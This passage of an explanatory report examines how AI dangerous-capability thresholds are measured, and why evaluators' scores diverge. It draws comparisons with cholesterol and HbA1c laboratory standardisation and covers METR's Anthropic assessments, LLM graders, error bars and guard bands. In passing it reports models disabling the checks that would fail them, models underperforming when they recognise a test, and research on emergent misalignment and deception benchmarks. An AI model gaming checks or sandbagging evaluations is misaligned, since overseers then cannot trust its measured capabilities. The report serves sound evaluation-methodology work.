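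Several of these verdicts rely on comparison with the previous model. An evaluator that repeats the same tests can detect a change even if nobody knows exactly what the scores mean. But a series of modest increases can eventually cross a threshold even if no single increase looks decisive. Mowshowitz also doubts that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Who tests the models

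Developers run most of the tests used to decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold. Government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test some models. The Mythos 5.2 card has a section on the British institute's work. Independent groups test models too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR.

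METR is a research organisation that studies how well AI models carry out long, difficult tasks. METR (2026) assessed whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Its staff had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, one of which was to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final version.

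Anthropic described the outside findings as consistent with its conclusion that Opus 5.5 was below the threshold for automated research. This is somewhat reassuring, but METR wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. The two organisations agreed on a verdict, which is a weaker result than matching scores on the same test. Agreement is also easier when a model is far from the threshold, as it was for patients whose cholesterol was far from a cutpoint.

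The law does not yet guarantee that an outside evaluator will check a developer's results. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California also requires developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to involve any.

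An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks. Its voluntary code of practice adds testing by independent evaluators, with exceptions such as models similar to one already shown to be safe. An audit or outside test would give a second view of a model, but the scores would be comparable only if both evaluators used the same tests in the same way.

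### A result close to the line

By November 2026 Anthropic was much nearer to its threshold for automated research. In September it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz reports that in early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3.

If METR's factor of 1.9 measures the same kind of progress as the threshold, it falls just short of the required 2. In a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain, a factor of 1.9 would bring a 65-fold gain (9 to the power of 1.9), compared with 81-fold at the threshold and 729-fold at a factor of 3. The estimate is so uncertain that the threshold may or may not have been met.

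Anthropic published two different determinations on consecutive days. In its system card of 9 November, the company wrote that it doesn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a prospectus filed with American regulators on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

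The wording of the threshold allows this, since it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Mowshowitz objected to the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. More precise measurement would settle only part of this dispute, because two people could accept the same estimate of 1.9 and still disagree about whether to judge the present model or the one expected next.

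Anthropic had anticipated the difficulty in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the threshold but wrote that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Why the same model can get different scores

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give a simple way to separate the sources of disagreement. They treat a model's score on a question as a sum:

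score = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

Here θ is the model's underlying ability on the question and ε is random error. The three terms between them are systematic shifts caused by the question's wording (x), by settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words (h), and by context such as the instructions it receives beforehand (c).

Repeating a test averages out only ε. If an evaluator uses the same wording, settings and instructions each time, the other shifts remain, just as a laboratory's bias remains after repeated blood tests. Two evaluators could therefore each get highly repeatable scores and still disagree. Jo and Wilson also show that the choice of statistical model affects the conclusion. If an evaluator gives more weight to questions that distinguish strong AI models from weak ones, two AI models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability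 estimates.

The number of attempts allowed can greatly affect a model's score. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, and the evaluator counts the task as solved if any of n attempts succeeds. The probability that the task counts as solved is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate with 1 attempt | With 5 attempts | With 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
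| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |

An evaluator that allows one attempt would report 10% for the model in the middle row, while one that allows ten would report 65%. The 65% figure is relevant if an attacker can check each result and try again, and the 10% figure is relevant if the attacker gets only one chance.

Developers sometimes fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers and prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late so that its teams could improve their elicitation, and it later lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid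 rushed work.

Safeguards can change a score even when the underlying model is the same. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, but in Anthropic's own results they scored 5.1 percentage points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In July, users had similarly thought Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside tester found that its weights had not changed, but that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older model.

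An evaluator therefore has to say which version it tested. The Mythos score is more relevant to what a thief could do with stolen weights, and the Fable score to what an ordinary customer could do.

The date of the test matters too, because developers adjust safeguards after release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly sends models the same 542 biology questions, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to about 57% in early November. Most other results barely changed over the month. These figures measure refusals, not dangerous ability, but an evaluator who counts refusals as failed answers would see a change in refusals as a change in ability.

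The test environment can introduce further differences. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reviews tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. In one online-shop test, the agent serves a customer played by another AI model. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The choice of tasks can cause larger errors. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in one airline-booking set.

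Most of these examples come from general tests rather than tests of dangerous abilities. They show how scores can diverge, but not how far apart two evaluators' scores would be on a weapons test, for example. Such comparisons are also harder to make in public. Caban cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 questions from public benchmarks, which found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

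### How one boundary value moved a result from 27% to 42%

Evaluators can disagree even when they score the same answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Position* by rescoring existing answers under different rules. The answers came from studies of *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects as well. The results concern the scoring of bad behaviour, not dangerous capabilities.

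In these studies, another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and, separately, for how well it fits human values. Researchers count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for values.

For a model trained on a legal dataset, the misalignment rate was 26.87% if a score of 30 didn't count as misaligned and 42.00% if it did, so about 15% of the answers must have scored exactly 30. Similarly, if a blood test's results clustered at exactly 6.5%, changing the cutoff from "6.5% or more" to "more than 6.5%" would reclassify everyone in the cluster.

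Gupta and colleagues also calculated a finer score by averaging the numbers the judge might give, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. An answer might then score 29.6 or 30.3 but would hardly ever score exactly 30, and the rate was 32.71% under either rule.

The next table includes two other models, which the researchers trained on harmless but unusual material. They trained one on statements of unpopular tastes in art and music, and the other on answers to ordinary questions about subjects such as manure.

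| Training data | Judge | Boundary score counted | Boundary score not counted | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | 42.00% | 26.87% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | 9.62% | 3.72% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | 12.87% | 8.02% | – |
| Manure and similar subjects | GPT-4o mini | 6.78% | 3.15% | 4.52% |
| Manure and similar subjects | GPT-5 mini | 7.18% | 5.18% | – |

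Changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised one rate from 3.72% to 8.02%, with the same answers and the same rule. The weighted average removes the problem at the boundary but can't show which judge is right. Researchers also couldn't use it with GPT-5 mini, because OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities for that model.

Comparisons between models were more consistent than the percentages themselves. Under every combination of judge and rule, the model trained on unpopular tastes had a higher rate than the one trained on manure and similar subjects. The order can reverse if the two rates come from different judges or rules. With the boundary score not counted, for example, the first model's rate is 3.72% when GPT-4o mini is the judge, while the second's is 5.18% when GPT-5 mini is. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend treating these rates as relative measures rather than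 absolute guarantees of safety, but a threshold requires an absolute measure.

Agreement between graders doesn't prove that a test is sound either. DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios that test whether a model will deceive people, reported 97.1% agreement between its judge and human graders. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of the scenarios had at least one version that left out a fact the model needed. In one of them, a client asks the model to present a certificate for a $50,000 charitable donation to the tax authority. The model is supposed to refuse because the client never made the donation, but only the judge is given that fact.

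### Automated graders as pass-or-fail gates

Many evaluators use AI models as graders because human experts are slow and expensive. A grader's errors matter most when its score decides whether something passes. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured such errors using answers whose correct grades were known.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions. Each answer had a ten-point checklist, and Zhu decided in advance which of those points the answer would contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each point was present, and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It was wrong on 4.7% of the points, nearly always because it accepted a point that was absent. It accepted 10.4% of the absent points and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. On average, it scored each answer about half a point too high.

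| Points needed to pass | Share of answers the grader passed or failed correctly |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% |
| 5 | 92.8% |
| 6 | 90.0% |
| 7 | 91.7% |

The grader made the most mistakes when the pass mark was 6, close to the average true score of about 5.5. Many results were then near the pass mark, as they were with the cholesterol cutpoints.

A lenient grader overstates a model's ability on a test of dangerous knowledge, which could lead to unnecessary safeguards, but on a test of whether a model has met a safety requirement, it passes some models that should fail. Readers can't tell from an overall accuracy of 90% whether a grader's mistakes are mostly lenient or mostly strict, so Zhu recommends reporting the rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately.

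Calculating those rates requires a set of correct grades. Some researchers use statistics that don't need one, but Zhu shows how these can mislead. One common measure of reliability was 0.52 for both the automated grader and the error-free grades. In simulations with the same rate of grading errors, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A low value could therefore mean that the answers were similar in quality rather than that the grader was poor. Zhu tested only one grader on one set of answers, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere, but the problem with the statistic doesn't depend on the grader.

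Two graders can agree often by chance. If each independently passes 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers therefore use statistics that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a developer may release a model.

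Caban examined 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Some of the 26 had no second grader to compare because a fixed rule scored every answer. Caban chose the papers for their prominence and relevance, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

To check the survey, Caban had three AI models classify the same papers. The four sets of answers agreed well on whether a paper reported any such measure, with an alpha of 0.83. Whether each paper had used a suitable measure was harder to judge, and the share of papers with a problem ranged from 61% to 84% depending on who was judging.

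## How far does the laboratory experience apply to AI capability thresholds?

The laboratory experience applies well to finding and reducing disagreement between evaluators. It helps less with choosing the score that should count as dangerous, because AI ability has no reference method and no outcome data like those from the retinopathy studies. The likely errors also differ from those in laboratories, since weak testing makes a model look safer than it is.

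### Matching the parts

Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, uses cholesterol as a precedent for measuring AI. Early cholesterol tests had too much error for researchers to compare populations, until the CDC gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method. Tempest-Walters wants similarly standardized scores for how well an AI system's advice fits an institution's policies and the evidence. The scores are meant for monitoring systems already in use, so the paper doesn't cover thresholds for dangerous abilities. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more general case for metrology, the science of measurement, and calls current AI evaluation a "wild-west" of results that can't be compared.

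The next table extends the comparison to capability thresholds. The matches, and the conclusions drawn from them below, are this report's own reasoning, not either paper's.

| In laboratory medicine | In AI testing | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cutpoint | Dangerous-capability threshold | Developers write most thresholds in words |
| Laboratory | Evaluator | An evaluator's skill affects how well the model performs |
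| Blood sample | AI model | Evaluators can test exact copies many times, but a developer can change a hosted model |
| Reference method | Agreed test procedure | No procedure defines the true value |
| Proficiency survey | Several evaluators testing one model | Evaluators have held only a few such exercises |
| Retinopathy data | Evidence linking scores to real harm | Very little exists |

### Two evaluators and a 60% threshold

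A hypothetical rule requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve 60% of a large class of dangerous tasks. Two evaluators each draw their own random sample of 200 tasks and give the same model one attempt at each. Evaluator A reports 64% and Evaluator B reports 55%, so only A's result triggers the stronger safeguards.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate the *standard error* of a score, which is the typical size of its chance error. If each task is either solved or not, the standard error is

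√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. This gives 3.4 percentage points for A and 3.5 for B. Independent errors add as squares, so the standard error of the gap between them is

√(3.4² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points

The 95% range for the true gap is 9 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or −0.6 to 18.6 points. This includes zero, so the evaluators cannot tell whether the 9-point gap comes from bias or chance. Two evaluators with no bias between them would differ by 9 points or more about 7% of the time.

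If they test five models, drawing new tasks each time, and the gap again averages 9 points, the standard error falls to 4.9 ÷ √5 = 2.2 points. The range narrows to between 4.7 and 13.3 points, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap.

The evaluators could also narrow the range in other ways:

| What the evaluators test | Standard error of the gap | 95% range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|
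| One model, separate task samples, one attempt per task | 4.9 | −0.6 to 18.6 |
| One model, the same 200 tasks | 3.5 | 2.2 to 15.8 |
| One model, separate task samples, six attempts per task | 3.3 | 2.6 to 15.4 |
| Five models, separate task samples that stay the same throughout | 3.3 | 2.5 to 15.5 |
| Five models, new task samples each time | 2.2 | 4.7 to 13.3 |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the evaluators' results on the same tasks. The third and fourth rows use an illustration from Miller in which the probability of success on each task is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The fourth also assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model.

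Using the same tasks is the easiest improvement, but testing a single model still can't show whether the bias is general, because A's prompts might suit that model unusually well. Cholesterol laboratories had the same problem with peculiarities in one patient's blood. Testing several models shows whether A usually gives higher scores.

Real tests may have larger chance errors than these calculations suggest. Tasks that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the standard error tripled here too, even the five-model gap could be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too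 small.

The rule also has to specify which tasks the 60% refers to. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the rule covered only a fixed set of 200 tasks, the choice of tasks would add no error, so the total error would be smaller. But someone planning an attack will not limit themselves to the evaluator's tasks, so a safety threshold normally has to cover the wider population.

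### No reference method

Even if the 9-point gap is real, it doesn't show which evaluator is right. In a dispute about cholesterol, the CDC could measure the sample with its reference method, but AI evaluators have no equivalent.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a score is an inference because it depends on a theory of what capability is. Most evaluators average the results on all tasks. Another theory treats capability as a set of separate skills and assumes that a model can do a task only if it has every skill the task needs.

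Averaging success rates across the steps of a project can give a very different result from measuring how often the whole project succeeds. Suppose a harmful project has six steps, and someone using a model succeeds at each of five steps 95% of the time but at the sixth only 10%. The average success rate is 81%, but the chance of completing the whole project is 8% if the steps are independent. With a 60% threshold, the model would be well above it by the first measure and far below it by the second.

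A threshold is possible even without a true value. The HbA1c scale is itself partly a convention, and evaluators could likewise agree on a test procedure and define the score as its result. But the HbA1c convention was useful to doctors because researchers had linked values on that scale to patients' complications.

### Why the highest credible score may matter most

Laboratory bias can go in either direction, so the average result from many good laboratories is a reasonable estimate of the true value. AI evaluators, however, are more likely to underestimate a model's ability than to overestimate it. A model can't usually solve a hard task by accident, but it can easily fail because of a bad prompt or too little computing time. If A's 64% is genuine, B's 55% may mainly reflect weaker elicitation. The higher score is then better evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

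The score has to be credible, though. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the testing bodies of ten governments, describes several ways scores can be too high. Models sometimes find the answers online or disable the checks that would fail them. Evaluators can also overfit by adjusting their prompts to the particular tasks they are about to score.

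To prevent overfitting, the guidance suggests using roughly 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. An evaluator with 200 tasks would then have only 40 to 60 left to score. At a score of 60%, the standard error would rise from 3.5 percentage points to between 6.3 and 7.7. Evaluators therefore need many more tasks to get both good elicitation and a precise score.

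Taking the highest score also favours lucky results. If five unbiased evaluators each tested a model with a true success rate of 60% on 200 tasks, the highest of their scores would average about 64%. An evaluator should therefore repeat the method that produced the highest score on new tasks before acting on the result.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. According to the network's guidance, a model's behaviour may shift even if it never mentions being tested, and researchers don't yet know how to measure this unspoken awareness. Under the guidance, evaluators should report any awareness a model expresses and discuss how it might have affected the results.

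If a model performs worse on dangerous tasks when it recognises a test, every evaluator could get a score that is too low. Comparing their results would not reveal the problem, just as comparing Japanese laboratories could not have revealed that the whole national HbA1c scale was low. Caban similarly notes that results from simulated customers who behave unlike real ones can agree and still be distorted.

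More realistic tests and checks on a model's behaviour in ordinary use would help. Both are harder for dangerous abilities, because evaluators can't let a model complete a real attack and most users never ask it to attempt one.

### What could play the part of retinopathy?

A capability threshold ideally marks the score at which serious harm becomes more likely. Researchers can't find that point the way DETECT-2 found the HbA1c level at which retinopathy becomes more common, because the harms are rare or have never happened. By the time enough disasters had occurred to plot a curve, it would be too late for the threshold to prevent them.

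Controlled trials of AI help to novices come closest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with or without AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks, although exploratory analyses suggested that they helped participants get further through the procedures. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show handling techniques that are hard to learn from text.

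Experts write many biology benchmarks in technical language, yet people often treat the scores as a guide to how much a model would help a novice. The trial suggests that the scores may overestimate that help. If so, a threshold on a written test might trigger safeguards before the model gives novices much practical assistance.

That conclusion applies to models from mid-2025, which are now well over a year old. The trial also gives only one point on the curve needed to set a threshold. To find where the help from models begins to rise steeply, researchers would have to repeat the trial with models of different abilities. Developers may release new models faster than researchers can run such trials.

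*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied work on computers, which is easier to organise than laboratory work. Ten people without science backgrounds did written tasks over two months, and 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. The tasks came from benchmarks, so the study measured how much AI helps people score well on tests and could not show whether they would succeed in a laboratory.

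In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive numerical thresholds from expected harm, calculated as the number of attempts × the chance of success × the harm from each success. For biological risks, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. Existing tests mostly cover stages where an attacker lacks information, rather than stages that depend on physical work or practical skill. If one of these physical or practical stages remains very difficult, a large improvement in knowledge may barely change the chance of success.

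### One model instead of a population

CAP could estimate what share of people a typical cholesterol test misclassified. An AI threshold has no comparable population, because each decision concerns one model. If an evaluator wrongly clears that model, the error may affect everyone who uses it or is exposed to its misuse, and errors on other models don't offset it.

An evaluator can run thousands of tests on a single model, whereas a patient can give only a limited amount of blood. Reducing chance error is therefore mostly a matter of paying for more tests. Bias is harder to reduce, as it was for laboratories that averaged repeated results.

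AI models also tend to improve from one generation to the next, so a developer's successive models may approach the same threshold and eventually cross it, whereas most patients' cholesterol never moves steadily towards a cutpoint. A bias then mainly affects when safeguards begin. If scores rise by 3 points a month, an evaluator whose scores are 9 points too low will trigger the safeguards three months late. When progress is slower, the same bias causes a longer delay and so does more harm, although each new model is then a smaller advance.

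### Sharing a sample and a procedure

Evaluators have already used an AI model much as a proficiency survey uses blood. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the measurement network was then called, reported that the three institutes' scores on school mathematics problems differed by more than 5 percentage points.

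The institutes shared their code and records and traced the discrepancies to differences in how their software read the model's answers and how long those answers could be. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. Laboratories go through much the same process when they recalibrate after a survey.

They also differed on a reading test, with scores of 73.3% in Britain, 77.5% in Singapore and 82.7% in the United States. The Americans had spent more time improving their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, so this time there was no error to correct. Testing a shared model can therefore reveal a difference in elicitation, but the evaluators still have to decide how much elicitation the test should include.

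Testing on a shared open-weight model may also create a problem like the matrix effect, which made survey samples behave differently from fresh blood. Evaluators whose results agree on Llama could still disagree on a newer commercial model with safeguards, different tools and a longer working time. They would need to compare results on shared models that resemble the ones they will judge, including some near the threshold.

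Recorded runs make it possible to check grading separately from elicitation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several automatic graders on the same 2,160 recordings of AI agents at work. The benchmark's own scoring rule agreed with an AI judge on only 56.2% of them, while the judge agreed with itself on 98.2% when it graded them again. Because the recordings were identical, differences in elicitation could not have caused the disagreement between the rule and the judge, and repeating the judge's assessment would not have revealed it.

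A fixed procedure goes further by specifying the tasks, tools, attempts and grading. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme announced in July 2026 in which NIST provides common data and scoring. NIST keeps the test data hidden from developers so their models can't learn the answers in advance.

But a fixed prompt may suit one model and not another. The network's guidance therefore recommends that grading always be comparable, while prompting can depend on the evaluators' purpose. For a capability threshold, evaluators could report one score from the fixed procedure, to compare evaluators and models, and another from the best elicitation they could manage, to decide on safeguards. The network's members plan to work on further guidance for AI agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice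 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Anterola and colleagues propose combining a shared procedure with a minimum threshold that every developer must meet. Their example is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI judged that its model had reached a cyber threshold and introduced safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

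Under the proposed minimum, both companies would have had to act, because any complete success within a set computing budget would count. This rule is clear, but the procedure also has to fix the number of attempts, or a developer could pass by making only a few.

### Reporting spread and adding a guard band

Evaluators can show uncertainty by reporting a range with every score. In the hypothetical example, A's 95% range is about 57 to 71% and B's is 48 to 62%. Both ranges include the 60% threshold, so neither result establishes whether the true score is above or below it, although the scores alone appear to contradict each other. Keller, Steed and Bergman note in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that some published results omit error bars.

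A useful report also describes how the evaluator got the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers the model version, the elicitation method, the grading and how graders' disagreements were settled. With those details, readers can look for sources of bias that the statistical range doesn't include.

A *guard band* accounts for the uncertainty by setting the score for action some distance from the threshold. Manufacturers use guard bands when they decide whether a part meets its specification. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows why a cutoff without one is unreliable. Even with a large sample, a process exactly at the limit passes only about half the time.

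For a model with a true success rate of 60%, the standard error on 200 tasks is 3.5 points. To detect that model 95% of the time, evaluators would need a margin of 1.645 × 3.5 = 5.7 points, so they would act on any score of 54.3% or higher.

| Model's true success rate | Chance of safeguards if evaluators act at 60% | Chance of safeguards if evaluators act at 54.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 1% | 11% |
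| 55% | 8% | 58% |
| 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 65% | 93% | over 99% |

With this guard band, A's score of 64% and B's score of 55% would both lead to safeguards, so the evaluators would agree on what to do despite disagreeing about the model's ability. They could still disagree about safeguards if their scores fell on either side of 54.3%, but a model cleared just below that score would be less likely to exceed the real threshold.

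Evaluators need a separate margin for bias. If their measurements could be as much as 9 points too low, they would have to act at about 45% to keep the same protection. Using 800 tasks instead of 200 would halve the margin for chance, to 2.8 points, but would not reduce the 9-point margin for bias. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accordingly expects better measurement to reduce "the need for large safety margins".

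Some guard bands come from a simpler rule. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) sets its limit for one kind of wrong prediction at half the 55.8% rate that random guessing would produce. This rule is easy to apply, but a margin derived from the measured error gives a known level of protection.

A guard band can sit on either side of a threshold. The US Department of Veterans Affairs used a higher HbA1c cutpoint, which protected patients from a false diagnosis but missed more cases. For dangerous AI abilities, a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm, so the guard band should sit below the threshold.

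Developers already do something similar without a numerical margin. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" biological threshold despite lacking definitive evidence. Anthropic provisionally applied its threshold for non-novel weapons to Claude Opus 4, also as a precaution. Outsiders could not have predicted either decision from a published margin.

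### Wait for agreement, or set thresholds first?

The case for waiting is that a number can look more reliable than it is. In the example, a developer free to choose its evaluator could publish B's 55% and avoid the safeguards. Another developer with an equally capable model might face months of delay because it used A. Under Caban's proposed minimum for agreement between graders, a score could not decide a release until graders applied the rules consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's objection that current tests cannot support a fixed set of numerical measures.

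The same assessment argues that developers should still publish the tests and thresholds they use, and keep the thresholds conservative until better indicators exist. Outsiders could then predict when safeguards would begin. Anterola and colleagues add that without a common minimum, a developer with weak thresholds puts pressure on the others to relax theirs. Waiting for better indicators would leave that pressure in place.

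Experts waited for laboratories to agree better on HbA1c before setting a diagnostic cutpoint, but they set cholesterol cutpoints before the accuracy goals, so there is a precedent for either approach to AI thresholds. AI is closer to cholesterol in one important respect, because developers have no established alternative test to use in the meantime. They will release models whether or not thresholds are set, and somebody will have to judge whether those models are dangerous.

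The choice also depends on the harm each error would do. A false alarm can delay a useful model, add expense and block legitimate research. A missed danger can leave an attacker with help that nobody can withdraw, especially if the developer has released the weights, because it can't recall every downloaded copy. The English hospitals, by contrast, could invite patients for a new HbA1c test.

A guard band implies roughly how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. If an unbiased evaluator with no other information gets a score of 54.3%, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that the model's true rate is 60% or more. Requiring safeguards at that score makes sense if missing a dangerous model would be at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems easy to justify for a catastrophic weapon, but it may not be for a minor type of misuse.

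The Singapore Consensus calls this choice an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may prove unnecessary, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence eases the dilemma. Just as a high cholesterol result led first to further tests, crossing a provisional AI threshold could lead to a test by a second evaluator, with tighter security while the developer waits for the result. A long halt would be harder to justify on the basis of one score near the threshold, unless the possible harm was so great that even a small chance of it was unacceptable.
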